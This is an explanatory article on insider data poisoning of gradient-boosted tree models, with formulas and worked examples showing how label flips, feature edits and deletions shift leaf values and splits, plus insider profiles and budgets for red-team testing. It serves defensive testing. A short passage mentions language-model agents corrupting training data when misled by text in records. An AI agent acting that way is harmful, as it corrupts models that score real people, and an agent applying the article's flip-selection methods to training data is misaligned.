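# Data Poisoning by Insiders in Gradient-Boosted Models: Effects, Detection and Red-Team Testing

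## How a gradient-boosted model learns from records, and what poisoning is

Gradient-boosted decision trees are a machine-learning method for predicting an outcome from the rows of a table. Lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, banks to flag fraud, and security firms to recognise malicious software. Data poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or removing rows that such a model learns from, in order to change the model. An insider, someone who already has permission to write to those rows, can do this without breaking in.

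Gradient boosting goes back to *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001). Its best-known program is XGBoost; LightGBM and CatBoost are common alternatives. Chen and Guestrin (2016) introduced the program in *XGBoost* and reported that, of the 29 winning entries the competition site Kaggle wrote up during 2015, 17 used XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks. Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda (2026), in *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost*, still rank tree-based models among the most competitive methods for predicting numbers from tables, though some newer models built on transformers (the neural-network design behind chatbots), such as TabPFN, have matched or beaten them in reported results.

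### Records, splits and leaves

A lender that wants to predict loan default, for example, might train a model on a table of past loans. Each row is a record, made up of features and a label. The features are what the lender knew when it made the loan: income, the ratio of debt to income, the number of late payments and the amount borrowed. The label is 1 if the borrower later defaulted and 0 if they repaid the loan.

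A decision tree sorts these records through a series of splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. For example, a split might separate borrowers with more than two late payments from the rest. Borrowers at or below the threshold go left, the others go right, and each group then reaches either another split or a leaf, where the sorting ends. Each leaf in a simple tree holds a label, "default" or "repaid", but in the trees that boosting uses it holds a number, which is given to every borrower who reaches that leaf.

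One tree of this sort is seldom accurate enough to be useful, so boosting builds many in sequence and adds up their outputs. The program starts with the same prediction for every record, for instance a value that reflects the default rate in the whole table. It then compares its predictions with the labels, grows a small tree that reduces the remaining errors, multiplies that tree's leaf values by a factor below one (the learning rate), adds the results to the records' running totals, and repeats. The learning rate limits the influence of any single tree and leaves some error for later trees to correct.

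A borrower's total, u, is on the scale of log-odds: the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Zero means even chances, and a positive total means that default is the likelier outcome. To turn the total into a probability p, the program applies the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

### How the program measures its errors

"Error" needs an exact meaning here. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is logistic loss. With y for the label, one record's loss is

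−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This is near zero when the model gives a high probability to what actually happened, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident of the opposite. For every record the program then computes two quantities:

g = p − y

h = p(1 − p)

The first derivative, g, is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the borrower's log-odds rise. It is negative for a borrower who defaulted, whose score should go up, and positive for one who repaid. Its size is the gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The second derivative, h, is the rate at which g changes. It is largest at p = ½, where the prediction is least certain, and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0 or 1.

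In *Understanding the XGBoost LogisticRegression Gradients*, a thread on the XGBoost forum, a user differentiates the log loss by hand, gets (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and asks why the source code has only p − y. The user differentiated with respect to the probability, whereas XGBoost differentiates with respect to the log-odds, because the trees' outputs are added on that scale. Converting the user's derivative to XGBoost's means multiplying it by the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which cancels the denominator.

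### How records set leaf values and splits

Suppose for a moment that the splits of a new tree are already in place and only the leaf values are missing. XGBoost approximates the loss by a quadratic curve. For a leaf with value w, the part of the curve that depends on w is Gw + ½(H + λ)w², and its lowest point gives the leaf value:

w = −G / (H + λ)

G is the sum of g over all training records in the leaf, and H is the sum of h over the same records. The penalty λ (lambda), which the modeller sets in advance, shrinks every leaf value towards zero. The effect is strongest where H is small, usually because the leaf has few records or because the model's predictions for them are already close to 0 or 1. If the borrowers in a leaf defaulted more often than the model so far predicts, G is negative and w is positive, so everyone who falls in that leaf gets a higher score.

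Another common formula replaces H with the number of records in the leaf (or their total weight), so the leaf value is the average error with its sign reversed (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018, *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*). To predict the effect of an altered record, a tester has to know which formula the pipeline uses.

The same sums decide where the splits go. To judge whether it should divide a group of records into a left part and a right part, XGBoost computes the gain:

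gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

- G_L and H_L are the sums of g and h over the records that would go left.
- G_R and H_R are the same sums for the records that would go right.
- λ is the penalty from the leaf formula.
- γ (gamma) is a fixed charge for the additional leaf.

The first two terms in the bracket score the two new leaves, and the third subtracts the score of the undivided group. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tree is better off without the branch if the improvement is smaller than γ. A split scores well when it separates borrowers whose risk the model has underestimated from those whose risk it has overestimated.

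To find the best split, the program sorts the records by one feature, computes the gain at each possible threshold from lowest to highest, and repeats this for every other feature. On very large tables it tries only a shortlist of thresholds. Chen and Guestrin's method spaces that shortlist by percentiles of the feature, with each record weighted by its h, so the loans the model is least certain about count most. At each split, the program also tries sending records with blank entries left, then right, and makes whichever direction gives the higher gain the default. An altered record can therefore change the splits as well as the value of its own leaf. It may tip the choice between two nearly tied thresholds, or reverse the path that every applicant with a blank income field takes.

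### Boosting and random forests

A random forest is the other common way to combine trees. It trains each tree independently, on a random part of the records and features, and then takes a vote. According to XGBoost's tutorial, a trained random forest and a trained boosted model are the same kind of model, a collection of trees. They differ in how the trees are trained, which matters a good deal for poisoning.

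In a random forest, an altered loan record affects only the trees whose sample includes it. In a boosted model, each tree depends on the ones before it, so the effect can spread. If the altered record changes a leaf value in the first tree, it changes p for every borrower in that leaf, and therefore the g and h used to build the second tree. *ZKBoost* (2026), a method for proving cryptographically that someone trained an XGBoost model correctly, gives this dependence as the reason certifying the training is so much harder than certifying one tree. Sharchilev and colleagues describe a "snowball" effect: the more change a leaf has accumulated, the further its value is likely to move in the next round. The approximation of theirs that needs the least computation ignores the dependence between trees, which they say amounts to treating the boosted model like a random forest.

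Later trees can partly correct the scores that an early distortion shifted, because they also learn from the clean records whose errors it increased. Boosting is therefore not always more affected by poisoning. Whether it is depends on the data and the settings, and can't be determined from the formulas alone.

### Poisoning and evasion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which separates attacks on training from attacks on a model already in use. An applicant who understates his debts to get under a threshold is attacking a model in use, which is called evasion. The model does not change, and only that applicant's score is wrong. A clerk who edits the records of past loans before the next retraining is poisoning the data, and the resulting model will score every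 later applicant, including honest ones.

NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions inserting and modifying training records but not deleting them, which is too narrow for a pipeline with insiders. Deleting a record removes its g and h from the sums, just as inserting one adds them, and Sharchilev and colleagues treat removal as setting a record's weight to zero. Someone who quietly drops the defaulted loans of one branch office has poisoned the model. Editing the stored trees or the training code also tampers with the model, but it involves a different kind of access and leaves no trace in the training table. NIST classifies direct control of the model as "model poisoning".

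### What an attacker may want

NIST's classification of poisoning follows a survey, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and both works distinguish three aims.

An attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy until the lender can no longer rely on it. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and Cinà and colleagues call it indiscriminate poisoning. It is the crudest aim and the easiest to notice, because ordinary performance measures fall unless the attacker has also altered the records used to calculate them.

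Targeted poisoning changes the outcome for chosen cases without affecting the rest. The target might be three named borrowers or a whole group that shares certain feature values, such as self-employed applicants in one region. NIST calls the second kind a subpopulation attack. Such groups are easy to define in tabular data, since anyone who can filter a spreadsheet can do it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a subpopulation attack requires little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned records proportional to the size of the group. If the group is small, overall accuracy will hardly change, and a lender who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack. NIST describes targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

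The remaining aim is a backdoor, in which the attacker plants an association between a trigger and a desired outcome, and the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger. In the best-known early case, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. In a loan table it would be a combination of feature values, such as a rare loan purpose together with a particular requested amount. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. An insider at a lender would have to enter applications that carry the trigger or have an accomplice submit them. A targeted attack does not need this second step, because it aims to change the model's decisions on the chosen applicants' unaltered applications.

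### How altered records reach the model

The means are separate from the aims, and the formulas show what each one touches.

A label flip turns a repaid loan into a default, or the reverse, and leaves the features alone. The record's g changes sign, so it pushes its leaf's value in the wrong direction. Flips are simple and work well against chosen cases. NIST observes that a few wrongly labelled records can be enough to teach a model the wrong answer. To lower accuracy across the board, flipped records may need to make up a large share of the data. Friedman recommended gradient boosting as "especially appropriate for mining less than clean data", which is more reassuring about clerical errors than about sabotage, because a saboteur can choose which labels to flip. Cinà and colleagues report earlier work in which random flips did far less damage than well-chosen ones. That work also found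 that identifying the worst set of flips was computationally intractable, so attackers have to settle for good guesses.

Clean-label poisoning changes a record's features but leaves its label correct. An edited income or late-payment count can send a record to a different leaf, where its true label adds to the wrong sum. NIST regards this as a realistic threat wherever the attacker can't control the labelling. This is often the case in lending, where the payment system records whether a borrower defaulted, while staff who don't control that record can correct the details of an application. However, clean-label backdoors typically require more poisoned records than backdoors with false labels.

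Adding or deleting records changes both G and H, and can also shift the candidate thresholds. An attacker who adds invented loans can choose any features and labels for them. Deletion doesn't allow that choice, but every entry left in the table is true.

### Why attacks on neural networks do not carry over

Most research on poisoning concerns neural networks, especially those that process images. The strongest attacks in that literature calculate which records to alter by solving two nested optimisation problems, which Cinà and colleagues write out in general form. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the model parameters that minimise the loss on the clean and poisoned records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses changes to the poisoned records that make the trained model do as badly as possible on a separate set of test cases. If the trained parameters respond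 smoothly to small changes in the data, the attacker can compute which direction to move each poisoned value, move it slightly, retrain, and repeat until the damage stops growing.

This procedure fails on decision trees because they don't change smoothly when a record changes. Raising one borrower's recorded income by a dollar usually leaves every split where it was. Raising it past another borrower's income may move the best threshold and change the tree beneath it. The model's response to the record therefore has zero slope between these jumps and no defined slope at them. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, conclude that the nested formulation cannot be applied to decision trees and that attackers need purpose-built algorithms. The gradient used in gradient boosting, g, doesn't help the attacker, because it measures how the loss responds to the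 model's prediction while the training records stay fixed. The attacker needs to know how the finished model responds to changes in those records.

Sharchilev and colleagues point out a partial exception. Only the structure of the trees changes abruptly when the weight of a record changes. If the splits are held fixed, the leaf values vary smoothly with that weight and can be differentiated. The resulting gradient is usable for very small changes but becomes unreliable when a change is large enough to move a split. Removing a single record can be enough to do this.

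An attacker can still search for damaging label flips without a slope to follow, but computing time limits the search. Trying every set of 10 flips in a table of 1,000 records would require testing about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. A greedy search tests each flip separately by retraining the model, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. Calzavara and colleagues estimate that choosing 500 flips among 5,000 records this way could require training up to 2.5 million trees. Their own attack, Timber, avoids most of that work by retraining only the branch that a flip affects. Attackers can also craft poison against a substitute model that has gradients and hope that it also works on the trees.

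Research on evasion suggests that the lack of a gradient offers little protection. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost with an attack that alters inputs at random and keeps any change that moves the score. It found XGBoost highly susceptible and attributes this to the flat steps between one leaf and the next. That attack targets a finished model, where each attempt takes one query, whereas each poisoning attempt requires some retraining. Timber's shortcut does not apply directly to boosted models. Calzavara and colleagues extend it to random forests, whose trees are independent, but in a boosted model a flip that disturbs one branch also changes the errors that every later tree is trained to correct.

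## Deciding which insider to test against

"An insider" is too vague to test against, because insiders differ in how much data they can change. One may be a clerk who can correct the default flag on fifty loans, and another an engineer who can rewrite the whole table. A model that withstands an attack by the clerk may fail badly against the engineer. Before choosing an attack, a tester has to write down which data the insider can change, how many records they could alter, what they know about the model and its checks, and what they hope to gain.

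In O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, Hall (2019) gave an early account of the insider threat to models used in ordinary business. Hall discussed linear and tree-based models trained on fixed tables, and observed that at many companies employees, consultants and contractors can reach the training data "with little oversight". Such a person could alter labels so that the model awarded large loans or cheap insurance to people like themselves. They could also make the model discriminate against a group of customers, or add a harmless-looking column whose values later change the predictions.

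Hall's other insider edits the live scoring code so that it approves an application with an absurd combination of values, such as an age of 0 with 99 years at the same address. This works like a backdoor but involves no poisoned records, so retraining on clean data would not remove it and testing the training data would not find it.

Hall presented all this as brainstorming, disclaimed any expertise in security, and reported no incidents or experiments. Because the attacker may be an insider, one suggested check is to score the company's own employees, consultants and contractors with the model and look for unusually favourable results. This takes little effort and might catch insiders who manipulated the model for their own benefit, but not those who did it for a friend outside the company.

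### Who can change what

Loan records start in the lender's day-to-day systems. Branch staff enter incomes and loan purposes, a nightly job imports credit-bureau data, and database administrators can usually change any of it. An insider with access here can alter features, invent loans or delete them. Comparing the training table with its source later won't reveal the tampering, because the source had already been altered.

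In fraud detection, an analyst often labels each case individually, while a lender is more likely to derive the label from payment history by a rule, such as 90 days overdue within the first year. At such a lender, a collections clerk who can mark a payment as received can flip one label at a time, but whoever maintains the rule can flip thousands at once. For example, raising the limit to 120 days changes the label from default to repaid for every borrower whose worst arrears fell between the two limits.

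Feature code turns the raw entries into the columns that the trees split on, for instance by counting late payments over the past 24 months. Data engineers and modellers usually share this code. Changing one line can alter a column for every borrower while the source tables stay correct. Some changes have no effect, because an exact split search uses only the order of a feature's values. Doubling every income in both training and live scoring, for example, would not change the model's decisions. Doubling incomes in only one region changes the order and can move splits. Doubling all incomes in training only would make every income threshold twice as high as it should be for live applicants.

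A script then splits the records into training and test sets, and a modeller usually controls that script. Many pipelines also hold back a validation set and stop adding trees once the loss on it stops improving. False labels in the validation set can change the number of trees as well as the reported accuracy.

Finally, the retraining job reads a snapshot of the table, trains the model and publishes it. Machine-learning engineers can usually change which snapshot the job uses, the penalty λ, the learning rate, and any weights on individual records. A weight multiplies a record's g and h, so one false record with a weight of 50 has the same effect on its leaf as 50 copies. If the weights sit in a column of the training table, changing them is data poisoning, and a poison budget that only counts records will badly understate its effect. Changes to the settings or the training code need a separate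 test.

### Automated accounts and software agents

Scheduled jobs write much of the data in such a pipeline. Their accounts often have broader permissions than any single employee has. Anyone who can edit a job's script can use those permissions, and the log may show only the job's name. A tester who interviews staff about their access but doesn't check the service accounts will miss some of the most powerful insiders.

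A company may also let a software agent built on a language model clean columns, propose labels or write feature code. The agent can damage the data because someone told it to, because text in a record misled it, or by mistake. Sandle (2026), in *Insider threats evolve as AI exposes hidden pathways across corporate systems*, reports that some security specialists think insider risk now depends more on how legitimate access, vulnerable systems and autonomous technologies interact than on malicious or careless staff. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a survey of executives, found that 36% of companies have no formal plan for supervising AI agents. Writer sells agent software with supervision built in, so it has an interest in that number.

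Why an agent misbehaves hardly matters for the test. The tester can treat the agent as an insider with its write permissions and the goals of whoever might be steering it.

### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

An outsider can also add records to the training table by applying for a loan. The applicant chooses what the application says, subject to the lender's checks, but the label depends on whether the applicant repays. Each application adds one record, and an applicant cannot edit or delete other people's records.

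*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists what each attack requires, separating control of labels from control of samples. A label-flip attack requires control of only the labels, while a backdoor requires control of the samples and sometimes the labels too. A fraud analyst may therefore be able to flip labels but not plant a trigger, while a branch clerk is limited to clean-label poisoning.

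Insiders also know more than outsiders. They may know which columns the model uses, which values the pipeline rejects and which reports people read. An outsider has to guess, so some malware experiments restrict the attacker's knowledge.

Access to the validation or test data is the most awkward advantage an insider can have, because it can hide the damage. Suppose 2,000 of a lender's 100,000 past loans went to self-employed applicants in one region, and 15% of those borrowers defaulted. An insider changes all 300 defaults to "repaid" before the pipeline sets aside a random fifth of the table for testing. The test set will contain about 400 loans from the group, about 60 of them with false labels. A model that has learned to predict repayment for the whole group will match all 400 labels, so the lender will measure 100% accuracy for the group when the accuracy against true outcomes is about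 85%.

If the same insider could write only to the training set, the test labels would still be correct. Even then, the model's mistakes on the group would add at most 60 errors to a test of 20,000 records, raising the error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

### How often insiders do this

Nobody has a good estimate of how likely insider poisoning is. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten named poisoning, and two named adversarial examples, a form of evasion. The interviewers suspected that this was partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public taught to post abuse in 2016, so these organisations may well have been thinking of an attack by outsiders. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

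The closest thing to a documented insider case is one anonymous survey answer. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and 17.3% had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. Most of their descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems, and only two described poisoning. One of those two respondents wrote that a partner company's labelling staff "feel threatened by automation, and either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", but did not say what kind of model was affected. The survey recruited volunteers, largely through personal contacts and online communities, so two answers in 139 do not give a reliable rate of poisoning.

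The respondents' most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that nobody outside could get at the data. Others said that their own people curated it. Both are decent arguments against an outsider threat, but having staff curate the data is close to being the very vulnerability an insider would exploit.

The 2023 survey has a similar gap. Grosse and colleagues asked its 271 practitioners about third-party access to their training data, and 71.6% said that the data was not accessible, while 6.6% said that it was open. An engineer with permission to rewrite every record would not have counted as a third party.

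The best-known case of alleged sabotage by an employee involves code. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern maliciously tampered with code in an internal research project in June and July, and says its official projects were unaffected. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as a large language model's training infrastructure. Neither account mentions altered training data, and both describe allegations, not court findings. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gives a damage figure of $10 million in its headline. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance called claims of losses in the tens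 of millions exaggerated and attributed the intern's actions to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

In the press, *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reported a far larger number, with 29% of employees admitting to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer (2026) and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives between December 2025 and January 2026. Writer's announcement didn't include the wording of the question, but its examples of sabotage were entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. That definition would include employees who are enthusiastic about AI and paste a spreadsheet into an unapproved chatbot.

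The employees in the survey were non-technical. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists departments such as human resources, legal and sales, where few people are likely to have write access to a training pipeline. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) gives a fuller breakdown of the previous year's survey, which produced a figure of 31%. In that survey, 27% of employees had entered company information into an unapproved tool and 20% were using tools their employer did not permit. About one in ten reported tampering with performance metrics to make AI look worse, doing deliberately poor work, or refusing AI tools or training. Altering training data was not among the reported actions. The 29% is evidence of resentment, and perhaps of bad tools, but not an estimate of how common data poisoning is.

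As of December 2026, there is no well-known, publicly confirmed case of an insider poisoning a tree-based model. This is only weak evidence that such poisoning doesn't happen. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and found that most rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations affected. They expect this to change as laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting compulsory. Meanwhile, a lender may never discover that an employee has altered its loan records, and one that does can dismiss the employee, retrain the model and tell no one, or record the matter as ordinary fraud.

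### Four profiles to start from

There is no usable data on how often different kinds of insiders poison data, so a tester has to choose profiles mainly by access. The four profiles below assume a table of 100,000 records. Their budgets are starting points for an exercise, not measurements of what real insiders do.

| Profile | Can change | Knows | Records to alter in tests | Plausible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
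| Labeller, such as a fraud analyst | Labels of the cases they handle | Each case's features and the labelling rules | 10 to 4,400 | Payment, grievance |
| Data engineer | Features, additions and deletions, often labels and test records | The tables and automatic checks | 1,000 to 10,000, or every record in a small group | Payment, grievance |
| Modeller | The split, record weights and validation data | The model, its settings and its tests | 10 to 1,000, chosen with the model's help | Grievance, better-looking results |
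| Contractor | One delivered batch of records or labels | The labelling instructions, little about the model | Up to the whole batch, perhaps 5,000 | Fear of replacement, payment |

Some evidence supports these motives. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a market in which criminals recruit employees to gain access for purposes such as fraud and account takeover. That is a reason to test against an insider who has no personal interest in the model. ByteDance's account of its intern fits a modeller with a grievance, and the labelling staff in the 2022 survey fit the contractor. In Angelo's report, 30% of the self-described saboteurs gave fear of losing their job to AI as their reason.

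Budgets need more care because the research literature is a poor guide to them. Grosse and colleagues cite a survey of poisoning papers, mostly about images, in which the attacks in 13 of 16 papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the rest altered more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacks altered a share in the same range, and in the other 12 they altered less. Grosse and colleagues consider such shares too generous to the attacker, based on how much of their respondents' training data came from public sources. That comparison suits an outsider, but an insider's budget depends on permissions, workload and review.

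A labeller who decides 20 cases a day for 220 days sets 4,400 labels a year, or 4.4% of the table. If a colleague rechecks a random tenth of all cases, the chance that 10 false labels all escape review is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For 50 false labels, it is about 0.5%. A tester might therefore flip 10 labels to simulate a cautious insider, 50 to simulate a reckless one, and all 4,400 as the upper limit if nobody rechecks anything.

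Job titles are only a rough guide to access, so where the table and the actual permission lists disagree, testers should use the lists. A finished profile might describe a collections clerk who can change the default flag on up to 50 past loans, can see those loans' features but not the model, cannot touch the test set, and wants self-employed applicants in one region approved. The trusted set then has to come from records this clerk could never have changed. If there is time for only one profile, the sensible choice is the account, human or automated, that can alter the most records without a second person's approval.

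## Calculating how far altered records move a tree and a score

Once a tester has chosen an insider and a poison budget, the formulas for leaf values and gain give a first estimate of what that many altered records can do. The calculations below use λ = 1 and γ = 0, the values XGBoost uses unless the modeller changes them. They begin with the first tree, where every record has the same p, and set p to 0.5, which suits a table in which about half the borrowers defaulted. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the program has estimated its starting score from the labels since version 2.0, unless the modeller fixes it, so a table with few defaults starts with a lower p.

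### Flips in a large leaf and a small one

Suppose 100 borrowers reach one leaf and 60 of them defaulted. Each default contributes g = −0.5 and each repaid loan g = +0.5, so G = −10. Every record has h = 0.25, so H = 25, and the leaf value is 10/26 = 0.385.

An insider now relabels eight of the defaults as repaid. G rises to −2, H stays at 25, and the leaf value falls to 2/26 = 0.077. At a learning rate of 0.3, the poisoned leaf raises each borrower's p from 0.5 to 0.506, instead of to 0.529 as the clean leaf would have done.

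A leaf with 10 borrowers and 6 defaults has a value of 1/3.5 = 0.286. Relabeling two of the defaults as non-defaults changes the value to −0.286, so the leaf lowers scores when it should raise them.

Because g = p − y, flipping a label changes G by 1, whatever p is, and does not affect H. One flip therefore moves a leaf value by 1/(H + λ), which is 0.038 in the large leaf and 0.286 in the small one. Turning the large leaf's value into its opposite would take 20 flips, or a fifth of its records, and the small leaf would take the same fraction. Sparse leaves are easier to reverse because a fifth of their records is only a few. A labeller who can safely flip ten labels will barely move a leaf of 1,000 borrowers but could reverse several leaves of 10.

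*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves a matching result for single trees. Many popular tree-learning methods withstand symmetric label noise, meaning random errors that are equally likely in either direction, as long as every node holds a large number of records. An insider's flips are neither random nor symmetric, so the proof does not cover them, even in large nodes.

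A lower starting score makes each flip move the leaf value further. If the 100 records start at p = 0.1, each h is 0.09 and H is 9. One flip then moves the leaf value by 0.1, which is 2.6 times as much as at p = 0.5.

Deleting a record usually does less than flipping it. Removing one default from the small leaf takes away a g of −0.5 and an h of 0.25, which leaves a value of 0.5/3.25 = 0.154. Flipping the same record would bring the value to zero. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, estimate the change in leaf value after a deletion as (g + hw)/(H + λ), which avoids recomputing the sums. Here the estimate is −0.122 and the exact change is −0.132. If the model already scores the borrower correctly and confidently, g is close to zero and deletion changes little, whereas a flip still changes G by 1.

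### Flips that change a split

A node holds 100 records at p = 0.5, of which 50 are defaults. The program is comparing two candidate splits on different features:

- Split A sends 50 records left, with 35 defaults, and 50 right, with 15 defaults. G is −10 on the left and +10 on the right, and the gain is ½(100/13.5 + 100/13.5) = 7.41.
- Split B sends 40 records left, with 28 defaults, and 60 right, with 22 defaults. G is −8 on the left and +8 on the right, and the gain is ½(64/11 + 64/16) = 4.91.

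On clean data, A wins easily. To make B win, an insider can flip defaults that A sends left and B sends right. Each flip weakens A by making its risky side look safer, and strengthens B by making its safe side look safer still. At least seven such records exist, because B's right side contains 22 defaults and A's only 15.

| Labels flipped | Gain of split A | Gain of split B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.41 | 4.91 |
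| 1 | 6.68 | 5.42 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 6.52 |

After two flips, split A is still just ahead of split B. After the third, the program chooses B for the node and builds everything below it from two different groups of borrowers. If all three flips had been among defaults that both splits send left, A would have stayed ahead, by 5.35 to 2.96.

A tester can find the damaging flips without trying every record. Calzavara and colleagues point out that, for any one split, there are only four kinds of flip: a positive or a negative label, on the left or on the right. Their attack uses this grouping on ordinary decision trees, and it also works for a single node of a boosted tree, because a flip changes G by 1 regardless of the record's score. They add that a single flip seldom changes the split at the top of a tree, where all the records are compared, and is more likely to change a split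 further down, where there are fewer records.

Gains calculated by hand may differ from a program's output by a factor of two. Chen and Guestrin include the ½ in their formula but omit it from their pseudocode. When γ is zero, omitting it doubles every gain and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) built a method for adding and deleting records without retraining the whole model, and tracked the best split as the data changed. Adding or deleting one record usually left the best split unchanged. When they changed between 0.1% and 1% of the data, the new best split was usually the one that had previously ranked second. For the lender's 100,000 loans, that is 100 to 1,000 records, which a data engineer could easily alter.

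Lin and colleagues also give a condition for a split to remain the best. If q is the share of records added or deleted, the best split's gain must exceed the rival's gain divided by 1 − q. By this condition, A should remain the best split even if up to a third of the node's records are deleted. Yet deleting just five defaults that A sends left and B sends right gives B the higher gain, 6.52 to 5.87. The condition may be a fair guide to routine updates, but it does not hold when someone chooses which records to add or delete.

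### Edited features and candidate thresholds

An insider can change the same split by editing a feature, without falsifying any labels. Suppose the insider edits the feature that A uses so that four defaults move from A's left side to its right. A's gain falls to 4.77. B does not use that feature, so its gain stays at 4.91 and it replaces A as the split.

This works only if no other threshold on the edited feature does better. The program can recover most of the original separation by moving A's threshold slightly if the four new values are just past it, but not if they lie among the values of borrowers far from it. A hand calculation for an edited feature therefore has to check the neighbouring thresholds too.

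The thresholds available depend on the training method. XGBoost's *Tree Methods* describes three:

- "Exact" tries every value in the data.
- "Approx" draws up a new h-weighted shortlist before each tree.
- "Hist" draws up one shortlist before training and uses it for every tree. It ignores h and counts only weights that the modeller supplies.

XGBoost now uses the "hist" method by default, which sorts each feature's values into up to 256 bins. In a table of 100,000 loans with widely varying incomes, each income bin holds about 390 borrowers. Changing an income within its bin has no effect on the model. Moving it to another bin moves the record's g and h to that bin, and may also shift the bin boundaries, since these depend on the ranking of the values. If an insider lowers 195 incomes from above a boundary to below it, the boundary moves down by about 195 places in the ranking, or half a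 bin, in every tree. Binning gives much less protection for features with few distinct values, such as the number of late payments, because changing a 2 to a 3 will usually cross a boundary.

Label flips can't change the shortlist of thresholds under "hist", because that shortlist doesn't depend on the labels. They can under "approx", because a flip in one tree changes the scores, which changes h and therefore the spacing of the thresholds for the next tree.

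LightGBM's *Parameters* describes a similar system with up to 255 bins and at least three records in each. LightGBM sets the bin boundaries from a sample of up to 200,000 records, so in a larger table some edited records may have no effect on them.

### Flipped records in later trees

After a few dozen trees, the model may score a defaulted borrower at p = 0.9. If an insider has relabelled that loan as repaid, its gradient is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, while its second derivative h is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A correctly labelled default with the same score has a gradient of −0.1, so it takes nine of them to cancel the gradient of one flipped record.

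Suppose a node has 12 flipped records and 108 correctly labelled defaults, all at p = 0.9. G is zero, so without a further split the node would leave every score unchanged. But if some threshold separates the 12 from the 108, splitting there has a gain of 33.5, more than four times that of split A, so the program is likely to choose it.

The 12 flipped records then have a leaf to themselves, with G = 10.8 and H = 1.08. The leaf value is −10.8/2.08 = −5.19. At a learning rate of 0.3, this lowers their log-odds from 2.20 to 0.64 and their score from 0.90 to 0.65 in one tree. If the next two trees isolate the same records, the score falls to 0.50 and then to 0.39. Any live applicant who reaches the same leaves gets the same reductions.

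This can happen only if the flipped records have something in common. If they all belong to self-employed borrowers in one region, a few splits can isolate them. The tree can't isolate twelve flips scattered across the table so easily, and the correct records around them will mostly cancel them out.

Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, trained XGBoost on a table of forest types with randomly altered labels and measured the growing gradients directly. By the tenth round, the mislabelled records had gradients averaging 1.5 times those of the correctly labelled ones. That is much less than nine times, as one would expect while many scores are still uncertain.

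A large gradient doesn't prove that a label is false, because a correctly labeled but unusual record has one too. In *ITBoost*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish false labels from unusual records by how erratically a record's errors change from tree to tree. They exclude deliberate and systematic errors from the method's scope, because these produce steady patterns like those of correctly labeled hard cases.

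### What the training settings do

XGBoost and LightGBM have quite different standard settings, so the same altered records can have different effects in each.

| Setting | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum H in a leaf (minimum child weight) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Minimum records in a leaf | No such setting | 20 |
| Tree size | Depth 6, so at most 64 leaves | 31 leaves, no depth limit |
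| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Records used for each tree | All | All |
| Cap on leaf values | None | None |

Raising **the penalty λ** from 1 to 10 cuts the effect of one flip from 0.286 to 0.08 in the leaf of 10 borrowers, and from 0.038 to 0.029 in the leaf of 100. Two flips still reverse the sign of the small leaf's value, because the sign depends only on G. Split A also still loses at the third flip, with a gain of 3.18 against 3.89. Raising γ doesn't change which split wins, because it lowers both gains by the same amount, though a large enough γ would leave the node unsplit.

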